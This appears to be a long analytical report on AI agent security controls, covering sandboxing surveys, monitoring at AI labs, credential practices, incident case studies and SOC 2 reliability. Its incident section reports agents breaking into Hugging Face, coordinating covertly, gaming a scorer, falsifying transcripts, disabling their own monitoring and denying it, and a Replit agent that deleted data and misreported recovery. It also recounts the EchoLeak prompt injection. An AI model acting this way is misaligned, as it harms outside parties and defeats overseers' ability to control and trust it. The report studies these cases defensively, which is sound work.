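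These percentages are approximate. Hu gives no project counts for them, and three don't match any whole number of projects out of 70. For example, 45% falls between 31 projects (44%) and 32 projects (46%). The tamper-evident group must be three or four projects, so one or two wrong entries would change its percentage a lot.

The larger differences are more reliable. About 62% of the projects had nothing stronger for isolation than a separate process, which can usually still read any file the agent's account can. Three quarters had no audit trail or only basic logs. The shop would probably have to add its own audit trail if it built its agent on one of these.

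The sample leans heavily towards small open-source software. Volunteers or small groups lead most of the projects, and only six are official products of major AI companies. Sixteen are variants of OpenClaw or related to it, so some design choices may appear several times because one project copied another. Each project counts once, regardless of how many users it has.

The figures can overstate isolation, because a feature in the code may not be in use. Among the 70 projects, OpenClaw includes containers in its code but runs its main session outside them by default, and IronClaw has a WebAssembly sandbox that doesn't cover every tool. The figures can also understate isolation, because a company can run a project with no sandbox inside its own virtual machine.

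Hu's combined figure for containers and WebAssembly is 38%, not far from the 30% of products for which Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing. The two samples are very different, so the similar results make it more likely that strong isolation was uncommon.

### How AI developers run their own agents

The companies that build the leading models also use agents internally to write code, run experiments and test other models. These agents can have access to production code and to the models themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gathers what the companies and outside evaluators have published about the controls on these agents.

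According to Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, only some of the company's internal agents run in a sandbox, and it uses various combinations of sandboxes and lists of approved websites. Opus 4.6 is an older model, so the practice may have changed. OpenAI requires isolation for any work that runs code written by a model or taken from another untrusted source. We can't tell from this which company is safer, because Anthropic was describing its practice and OpenAI was stating a rule. Charnock and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators check whether staff follow such rules, and whether agents outside a sandbox have access that calls for one.

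The evidence about monitoring is better because outsiders have tested it. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitoring didn't cover agents that ran outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool. It also missed every call made by a subagent, an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed the subagent problem in less than a day. METR also found that changing one setting could make the system mislabel an agent's activity and become much less likely to check it. METR described this flaw as hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an ordinary outside test would probably have missed it.

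OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic in one category of agent activity. But it wasn't running its monitors of agents' reasoning on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A company can therefore truthfully report nearly complete coverage of its coding agents while not monitoring a riskier group at all. Investigators of the break-in estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because containers had restarted or runs had ended early.

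Recording an agent's reasoning helps monitors catch bad behaviour. In METR's experiments, monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average without access to the reasoning and 80% with it. This benefit may shrink, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do more work without writing out its reasoning than the company's earlier models could. Logs of tool calls and their results will still be useful, provided the agent can't alter them.

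All of this evidence comes from companies that chose to publish it or gave evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues argue for giving evaluators more access, so they have a reason to emphasise gaps. But METR found gaps through direct tests, and these companies have more security specialists than most vendors of support agents.

### Who holds the keys

Code reviews can show how an agent could log in, but only the company that runs it knows which credentials it actually uses. Postman, which sells tools for building and testing APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), asked nearly 9,000 developers, software architects and executives about this in 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports these results:

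- A quarter of organisations had agents calling their APIs in production.
- About four in ten respondents hadn't worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents.
- Three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program.
- About a third gave each agent its own identity.
- Fewer than a quarter kept a list of their agents, and fewer than a quarter monitored what they did.
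- Only 9% had a process for retiring an agent.

Sharing a key with another program causes the same problems as borrowing an employee's login.

The figures for lists, monitoring and retirement are hard to interpret because three quarters of the organisations had no agents calling their APIs in production, and many of those may have had nothing to list or retire. Separate figures for companies that already run agents would be more useful to a buyer, but Pogorelec doesn't give them.

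Companies that design their APIs before the software around them were more likely to list their agents and give each one an owner and an identity. Yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that don't work this way at all. One likely reason is that they run many more agents, so they have more chances to share a key. Postman's researchers point out that this is only a correlation, and that the first group included more executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do every day.

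The sample is well above the roughly 5,700 people surveyed for Postman's *2025 State of the API Report* (2025). A random sample of 9,000 people would have a margin of error of about one percentage point. But people who answer an API company's survey are probably more interested in APIs than most, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that. Postman also sells Passport, which Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, promotes as a way to control agents' access to APIs. The survey's first recommendation, to give every agent its own identity, is sound, but a vendor of identity tools was unlikely to conclude that shared keys are acceptable.

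The same applies to Okta's *Businesses at Work 2026* (2026), which says that companies' identity systems are struggling to keep up with agents. Okta sells identity software, and the report draws on data from its own platform and a survey of more than 200 executives. But evidence from code is consistent with the report's claim. About half of the MCP tool servers in the analysis Ganesan cites relied on static keys or personal access tokens.

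### Where the evidence agrees

Both products that IBM tested ran agents' code in containers, so they would have counted towards the 31% in Hu's survey. Yet one container gave the testers access to other repositories' code, and the other kept files between sessions. The shop could therefore have a supplier's sandbox tested instead of asking whether the supplier uses containers. A tester could run a program inside the sandbox to try to contact an unlisted address and look for files from an earlier ticket.

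The studies also found that teams often can't see what their agents are doing. IBM's testers found internal steps missing from logs, METR found agents that the monitoring didn't cover, and most of the projects Hu studied had poor records or none. The teams range from major AI developers to small open-source projects, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the problem.

The penetration tests and the surveys both found the mistake of giving an agent access that isn't tied to its task. The bug-fixing assistant could reach repositories unrelated to its task, and many companies in Postman's survey let agents log in with credentials meant for other software.

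The studies' biases don't all push in the same direction:

| Evidence | Whose agents it covers | How the selection could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's penetration tests | Two commercial products in 2025 | Testers with source code find more flaws, and tests that find nothing are less likely to appear in a paper |
| Hu's design survey | Mostly small open-source projects | Weakly controlled hobby projects count as much as widely used products |
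| Reports on AI developers | Companies that publish details or admit evaluators | More secretive companies may have weaker controls |
| Postman's and Okta's surveys | Companies whose staff answered, plus Okta's customers | Vendors choose the questions, and executives may overestimate their companies' controls |

The first two rows probably understate how secure agents are, the third may overstate it, and the surveys could err either way. None of the percentages is a good estimate for the shop's own vendor, but the shop could sensibly start by checking for gaps that appear in all four kinds of evidence, such as poor monitoring.

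## What incidents show about the controls

An incident shows how far the harm spread and who noticed it, which a penetration test can't fully show because the tester stops before causing real harm. The cases from 2025 and 2026 include thefts by outsiders and overreach by agents that nobody had attacked. For each one, a buyer would want to know which of the five requirements were in place, which failed or didn't apply, what limited the damage, and how long detection took.

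### Attackers who used valid access

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, connects it to customers' other systems, such as Salesforce, where many businesses keep sales and support records. Each connection relies on an OAuth token, which gives Drift access without a password.

*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, reports that attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole Drift's tokens. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that the attackers used the tokens to copy Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known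 theft and roughly five months after the attackers first got in. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* puts the number of affected customers at up to 700.

Salesforce accepted the attackers' tokens because they were genuine, so the attackers didn't need to fool the chat agent, and encrypting the stored records would have made no difference. One of the queries Larsen and colleagues published retrieves up to 10,000 support cases. If Salesforce had applied the shop's limit of 100 records an hour, copying 10,000 cases would have taken more than four days.

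The attackers then searched the copied data for passwords and cloud keys. Support cases can contain keys because people paste them in when asking for help. One stolen token could therefore give the attackers access to systems that had never been connected to Drift.

Narrow permissions did limit part of the theft. The attackers also used Drift tokens to read email in Google Workspace, but they could reach only the accounts specifically connected to Drift. They deleted their query jobs, but the audit logs were intact, so customers could still find out what data they had taken.

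Larsen and colleagues don't mention whether Salesloft held a SOC 2 report at the time. Even if it did, a buyer would need to know whether the report covered Drift and the development platform. Without that information, the theft is poor evidence for or against SOC 2.

EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and files. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question from the employee, it could send private data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Copilot had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

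Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers, so there is no known exploitation. Copilot had the same permissions as the person using it, so an attacker could have stolen only what that person could read, though for a senior manager that might be a great deal. Microsoft also restricted the addresses from which Copilot's replies could load content, but data could still be sent out through one of the approved services. The employee's encryption and login would both have worked normally throughout such an attack.

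### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's production database, with no attacker involved. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and, by his account, had told it to change nothing without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives.

Replit's agent had valid access to the live database, and the instruction not to change anything was only in the text the model read. A role that could write to a test copy but only read the live data would have prevented the deletion, whatever the model produced. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, which has the same effect.

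Lemkin noticed quickly because he was working with the agent himself. The agent told him it couldn't restore the data, but he tried the restore function and it worked. Of the five requirements, only SOC 2 addresses backups, and only if the report includes the availability category. The agent's wrong answer also shows why it is important to check the system itself after a failure instead of relying on the agent's description.

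### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The best-documented case of overreach occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The company had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. Agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, because they expected to find material there that would help them pass.

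Several of the five requirements were in place. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each agent ran in its own container, without direct access to the internet. Agents could install software only through an internal package service, which could reach the internet to download packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to send requests on their behalf. On 9 July, the network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to connect to the internet, and the agent then reached it through the package service.

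Access control was weaker. In May and June many agents shared one credential for the package service, and that credential also let them leave files there. They used the files to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. In early July OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new workloads and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. But on 8 July an agent found a way to leave messages there without any credential. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used this new message board by 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

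The agents got into Hugging Face partly by using 14 user credentials they found in a public dataset. They then ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, obtained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI had warnings well before this:

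| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to the test and advised that it could continue |
| 5 July | An alert after the package service failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and revoked credentials; testing resumed on 7 July |
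| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the break-in on 20 July |

The monitoring tools therefore worked at least three times, and people twice decided that the test could continue or restart. The alert that ended the test came 11 days after the agents regained internet access on 8 July and 54 days after their first successful connection on 26 May.

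Hugging Face responded faster to its intrusion, which began on Saturday 11 July. By the following Thursday, the company had detected it, closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI system that sorts security alerts. The company then used AI agents to review more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets. Afterwards it changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

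The agents also tried to interfere with the audit trail. Greenblatt reports that they planted false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the dataset. They changed some logs they could reach, but the investigators found no case of them altering the source from which OpenAI produced the transcripts. A record outside the agents' reach therefore survived a determined attempt to change it. But some transcripts accurately recorded a false result, the same weakness that Dai and colleagues demonstrated in *Hearsay*.

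OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved those monitors using lessons from this incident. The alert would also have needed a better response than alerts received in June and July. Under OpenAI's new procedure for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the shop, an injected agent with no daily cap could pay out $60,000 in those 30 minutes.

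OpenAI also stopped using the internal model that had caused most of the damage, removed the package service from that research environment, and required a microVM for every workload there. On 16 November, California sued the company. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The warnings in May and June could matter to that claim, because good logs are also evidence of what a company could have known.

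### Harm to people outside the company

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed earlier training and test records. In mid-August it found that on 18 June one of its models had broken into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. In September, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

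The agent had no account or password for the Australian portal. It made the server run instructions sent through a public interface, so it had no role to restrict or key to revoke. The fault was in the portal's software, but OpenAI could probably have prevented the access by blocking every destination that the task didn't need.

The delays in this case continued after someone had found the problem. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) assembles the timeline from statements and news reports:

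1. The agent entered the portal on 18 June.
2. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, about two months later.
3. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox.
4. Someone read the email on 11 September, and Services Australia told the national cyber agency, ASD, on 15 September.
5. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

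The email arrived 84 days after the break-in. For nearly four weeks of that time, OpenAI knew but hadn't told the agency. The company has said that it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. A contract could require a vendor to report a suspected incident to a named person within a fixed time, even if the investigation is incomplete.

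Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar problems with the company's own agents. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

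On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it submitted a police tip claiming to have seen someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's instructions to the model. They banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't ban submitting forms in general.

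Someone could easily write that list and miss the tip page. A browser tool that submitted forms only on sites an administrator had approved would have covered the tip page and anything else the list left out. A good egress filter likewise allows traffic only to approved destinations.

The tip did little harm, but Anthropic's controls had nothing to do with that. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the tip never reached detectives because the police system marked it as spam. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it. The company turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

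In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the company running the agent lost nothing, so no missing money or customer complaint prompted it to investigate. The shop would likewise have no such prompt if its agent sent false information to a courier or a stranger. It might find the problem by checking the mail gateway's record of recipients, but not by checking payments against the bank statement.

### Tests that weren't isolated

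Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Its later paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), attributes them to a configuration mistake. Anthropic and its evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the real internet. It had no network sandbox, so Claude could reach outside systems without having to break out of one.

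Trying to contact an outside address from inside the environment before each test would have revealed this. The shop should repeat that check after any change to its agent's network settings, because a setting that was correct when an accountant reviewed it may be wrong a month later.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. That search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and in August the company found the fourth case, from January, among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, and found no worse case. One person spending a minute on each of those 9.2 million would need about 77 working years, so a company that plans to read its logs only after an incident also needs to plan how it will review them.

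### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company thought the behavior could be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

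Whatever the explanation, both agents were able to change a control meant to monitor them. Separation of duty would help here too. If the shop's agent can restart a server or edit its settings, the alerts and the log should run somewhere the agent's account can't reach, and a person should approve any change to them.

### The cases compared

"Unclear" in the table means that the published accounts leave the point open.

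| Case | Setting | Controls in place | What failed or didn't apply | What limited the damage | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens, 2025 | Customer product | Account-level limits, logs; isolation not disclosed | Stolen tokens were valid; encryption didn't apply | Only connected accounts were open; companies revoked the tokens | 12 days from first known theft to revocation |
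| EchoLeak, 2025 | Customer product | User's own permissions, limits on outside content | An approved service offered a way out | Researchers found the flaw first | No known attack |
| Replit database, 2025 | Customer's project | Unclear | Agent could write to live data; the ban was only an instruction | The restore function worked | Soon afterwards, by the user |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Security test | Containers, network limits, alerts, logs | Package service led outside and took messages without a credential; staff let the test continue | Hugging Face detected it and replaced credentials | 11 days at OpenAI, at most 5 at Hugging Face |
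| Medicare portal, 2026 | Research model | Logs; isolation unclear | No login was needed | Agent apparently reached no personal data | About 2 months |
| False police tip, 2026 | Internal test | Written instructions, logs | Nothing blocked forms; internet was open | The police spam filter | About 2 months, including reporting |
| Claude's four security tests, 2026 | Security test | Logs; isolation intended | A mistake left the internet open | Unclear | About 7 months for the January case |
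| Weakened monitoring, 2026 | OpenAI's internal use | Monitoring | Agents could change it | Unclear | Unclear |

SOC 2 has no column because there is almost nothing to put in it. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor Google's account of Drift mentions a SOC 2 report. Five of the eight cases happened in AI companies' own research or internal work, and a SOC 2 report on the product customers buy doesn't have to cover those systems.

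Encryption is also nearly absent from the table, but for a different reason. In these cases, the person or agent reading the data either had valid access or had taken over a machine that did. Stealing an encrypted backup yields nothing worth reporting, so the table wouldn't include cases where encryption worked.

### Credentials, open paths and unread logs

The Drift theft, the Hugging Face break-in and the deletion at Replit all involved valid credentials, and in each case a system did what its access rules allowed. Shorter credential lifetimes and narrower scopes would have helped with all three. A Drift token that expired after an hour would have been useless by August if the attackers couldn't renew it. The Replit agent needed a role that couldn't write to live data.

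The cases also show a limit to credential controls. The Medicare portal and the police form required no login, so restricting the agents' own accounts would not have protected them. Only limits on where the agents could connect or what they could submit would have. A company that gives its agent a browser takes on some responsibility for every website with a poorly secured form.

Most of the cases involved an open network path, often one that the people in charge believed was closed. OpenAI's containers had no direct internet access, but the package service did. Anthropic's test environment was connected by mistake. Microsoft's list of approved services included one that could pass data on. To find such paths, the shop could have a tester list every service the sandbox can reach and try to send a message out through each one. Testing only the direct connection would have missed the path through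 OpenAI's package service.

Logs existed in nearly all of these cases. Hugging Face used them to reconstruct the attack, and OpenAI and Anthropic used them to find cases they had missed. But reading them two or seven months later was too late to prevent the incidents. The shop's $6,000 daily refund cap wouldn't make up for such a delay. Ordinary refunds come to about $4,000 a day, so an attacker who took only the remaining $2,000 could collect $168,000 in 84 days. A daily comparison of refunds with returned goods could find the theft on the first day.

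Someone also has to act on what the logs show. OpenAI's June alert came in on a Saturday, and the people who received it correctly worked out which test had caused it, then let the test continue. They may have thought that strange network activity was normal for a hacking test. A written rule, such as "stop the run if an agent contacts any system outside its task", would have left less to their judgment late that day.

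### Why incidents are uncertain evidence

Incident reports rarely cover attacks that a control stopped, so the table contains many controls that failed and few that worked. It can't be used to calculate how well any control performs, because that would also require knowing what share of all agents use the control, and incident reports almost never include that figure. For example, suppose that eight out of ten agents in reported incidents ran in containers. If eight out of ten of all agents run in containers, then containers have no apparent effect, but if nine out of ten do, the incidents suggest that containers help.

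One exception is a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate for that test could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate comes from a single hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so it should not be used to estimate how often agents would take such actions in routine work such as customer support.

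Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the table's 2026 entries largely because they searched their records and published what they found. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more incidents that METR has documented across all the major AI companies. A developer that never reviewed its transcripts would appear to have had no incidents, and buyers who penalize disclosure would encourage developers to skip that review.

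OpenAI helped to set the limits of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the alert of 27 June and the events of 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the account of which controls were in place comes from OpenAI itself, which now has a lawsuit to defend. The findings on the agents' behaviour are more reliable because the investigators took no payment and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning.

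Most of the 2026 cases come from evaluations or research instead of customers' deployments, so they could overstate or understate the risk in production. The tests ran with fewer safeguards than products have. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in production, although this is the company's own preliminary measurement. Many of the test's tasks were also very hard. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Customer support rarely involves such difficult tasks, but the shop's agent will also get requests it has no proper way to fulfil.

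On the other hand, the agents in OpenAI's test started without a customer database or a refund tool and had to find credentials for other companies' systems. The shop gives its agent working credentials on the first day. An agent in production may be much less likely to look for a way around its limits, but if it does, it needs far less ingenuity to do damage.

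## Whether audits and certificates go with better security

Published accounts of incidents rarely mention SOC 2, so they can't show whether companies with a SOC 2 report suffer fewer breaches. Testing this directly would require tracking many companies with and without a report, which is hard to do for SOC 2. Most of the evidence therefore concerns related questions, such as whether ordinary security controls reduce attacks and whether holders of a simpler UK certificate make fewer insurance claims.

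### SOC audits and ISO certificates

Schoenfeld (2024), in *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits*, found that 29% of companies in the S&P 500 index had a SOC audit, a family of examinations that includes SOC 2. Having one was associated with about $900,000 a year in extra fees to accountants. Schoenfeld argues that if managers buy these audits only when the benefits exceed the costs, the benefits must be worth at least the fees. But those benefits may come from sales rather than better security. Schoenfeld (2020), in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?*, an earlier version of the study, notes that a company without an audit may lose contracts, and that having one doesn't guarantee that a company won't be breached.

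Schoenfeld measured who buys SOC audits and what they cost, but not how often the buyers suffer breaches. A researcher comparing breach rates would need to know which companies have reports, and most companies in Schoenfeld's sample don't list theirs online. The sample would also have to be large, because serious breaches are rare. If 2% of unaudited companies had one each year and an audit halved that to 1%, a study would need about 2,300 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than the S&P 500 contains.

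Research on the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 is mixed. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, cites two examples. Toftegaard (2022) found that certification had mixed effects on the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. Malliouris and Simpson (2019) found that share prices tended to do worse than expected when companies became compliant, but this isn't evidence about breaches, because investors may have disliked the cost of compliance.

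### Why well-protected companies can look less safe

Security spending can look harmful if its timing is ignored. Gandal and colleagues cite a study by Angst and colleagues in which US hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. One likely reason is that companies buy protection after an attack. Kwon and Johnson took timing into account and found that hospitals that had invested before a breach were less likely to have one later.

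Gandal and colleagues had the same problem with a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses. Among the 993 businesses that knew about a June 2017 government security directive, those with more controls reported more incidents. To get around this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many controls a business has and affects incidents only through those controls. Their instrument was whether the business had fully implemented the directive, which came out about two years before the period in which they counted incidents.

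| | Fully implemented the directive | Partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of controls, out of 20 | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Had to handle an incident in the past year | 42% | 49% |

The simplest version of the method divides the difference in incidents by the difference in controls:

(49 − 42) / (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ 6.4 percentage points fewer per extra control

The researchers' full model also adjusts for size, industry and internet use. For large, high-revenue businesses that use cloud services, the estimated chance of an incident is 81% with 13 controls and 58% with 18, a drop of about 4.6 percentage points per additional control. For the riskiest businesses, adopting a full set of six basic controls, including two-factor login, regular updates and encryption, reduces the chance from 80% to 42%.

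This is good evidence that ordinary controls work, but it depends on the instrument being valid. A business that works through a directive of more than 140 pages may also train its staff better, and the estimated effect of the controls would then include the effect of the training. The survey also counted failed attacks that a business had to handle, and only about one in ten of the affected businesses reported harm. The businesses described their own controls, so the results don't show what an outside examination would add.

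### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK certificate for five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and defences against malware. Organisations assess themselves for the basic level, and a certifier checks their answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. According to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), data from 2022 suggest that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech by a UK government minister, puts the figure at 92%, based on "recent insurance data".

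Organisations choose whether to get the certificate, so careful ones may be more likely to have it. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held one, fewer than 1%. Pye Tait Consulting found that certificate users rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never had one. Users also thought they would very likely have adopted the protections anyway.

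This kind of selection could produce the whole 80%. Suppose careful organisations make 2 claims a year per thousand policies, careless ones make 11, and the certificate has no effect. If all certified organisations are careful and nine in ten of the others are careless, the uncertified group will make about 10 claims per thousand. The certified group would then have about 80% fewer claims even though the certificate prevented none. Such a wide gap between careful and careless organisations seems unlikely, so the protections probably do prevent some claims, but the percentage alone is not enough to work out how many.

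The claims figures also cover all five protections together, so they don't show whether access control matters more than updates. They don't separate organisations that assessed themselves from those that were independently tested.

The evidence is weaker for buyers who require the certificate from their suppliers. The minister said these buyers have fewer incidents involving third parties. But when Pye Tait Consulting asked organisations that use the scheme to manage supplier risk, 8% had noticed a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% were unsure or could not say.

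### What researchers have measured for AI agents

None of these studies covers AI agents. Researchers have measured how often attacks on agents succeed in tests, and AIUC-1 adds tests of individual products. Those results don't show whether certified agents cause smaller losses than uncertified ones once customers are using them. The joint AICPA and AIUC certification that Bramwell reported in October 2026 is too new to have a useful claims record.

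AIUC may eventually be able to make the comparison, because it both certifies and insures agents. For the result to be convincing, AIUC would have to publish the number of agents and claims in each group and compare agents with similar powers. An agent that only answers questions will probably cause fewer losses than one that issues refunds, whether or not it has a certificate.

The results for older controls may not carry over to agents either. Two-factor login is one of the six basic controls in the Israeli study, but it wouldn't have stopped the Drift theft, because the stolen tokens worked without a login.

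### How reliable the examinations are

Dozens of companies now sell software that helps with SOC 2 examinations. The software can save a lot of work by letting an accountant collect evidence directly from a client's systems instead of asking for dozens of screenshots. But the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) reports that some vendors promise compliance within weeks or even hours. Some also refer clients to networks of accounting firms, with marketing that alludes to thousands of reports a year.

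If an accounting firm has ten examiners who each work 1,800 hours a year, and it issues 1,000 reports a year, it has 18 hours per report to understand the system, test the controls and write up the results. Schoenfeld estimates from the extra fees that a large company's SOC audit takes about 3,000 hours. A start-up with one product needs far fewer, but 18 hours would leave little time to investigate an unfamiliar agent.

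Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are identical except for the client's logo. Most of the critics in the article work for firms that compete with the cheaper ones, so they have a commercial reason to complain. The software vendors argue that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

The AICPA, which also represents accountants, has nevertheless taken the problem seriously enough to change its guidance on peer review, in which outside accountants inspect a firm's work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes an alert from May that warns reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A copied report can look perfectly reasonable on its own. If a reviewer finds warning signs, such as unrealistic timelines, the response may be to:

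1. select several examinations, often about five, from different partners at the firm
2. compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's
3. check whether the risk assessments, controls, sample sizes or tests are identical

If the firm hasn't adapted its work to each client's risks, the reviewer will probably classify the examinations as "nonconforming", meaning they don't meet professional standards. The firm may then have to revise its quality system or have outsiders review its completed work. AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews early in each review, starting on 1 June.

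These changes should make it harder to sell copied reports, but a firm could tailor every report to its client and still never ask about prompt injection.

### Accountants who depend on software vendors

A company that wants a SOC 2 report pays the accountant who examines it, which already creates a conflict of interest. A software vendor that brings the two together can add another. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists arrangements that may threaten an accountant's independence or the quality of the evidence:

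- The accountant gets a large share of clients from one vendor.
- The vendor has a right to observe the examination or sit in on discussions with the client.
- The vendor sets the deadline or the examination fee.
- The accountant has to pay the vendor for access to evidence.
- A contract forbids criticism of the vendor, which could stop the accountant from telling the client about a problem.

If safeguards can't reduce a significant threat to an acceptable level, the accountant should decline or stop the work. Accountants are also responsible for how others market their services, so a vendor's promise of a "100% pass rate" can put the accountant in breach of the AICPA's ethics code. Revisions that clarify the independence rules for this kind of work took effect on 15 June 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy. But most of the new software vendors aren't accounting firms, so the ethics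 code doesn't bind them.

In 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve, a start-up that sold compliance automation, of generating fake compliance reports, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists identical audit reports and fabricated evidence of controls among the accusations. Delve has disputed the allegations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Its co-founder admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of an April TechCrunch report. Delve said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free new audits and penetration tests.

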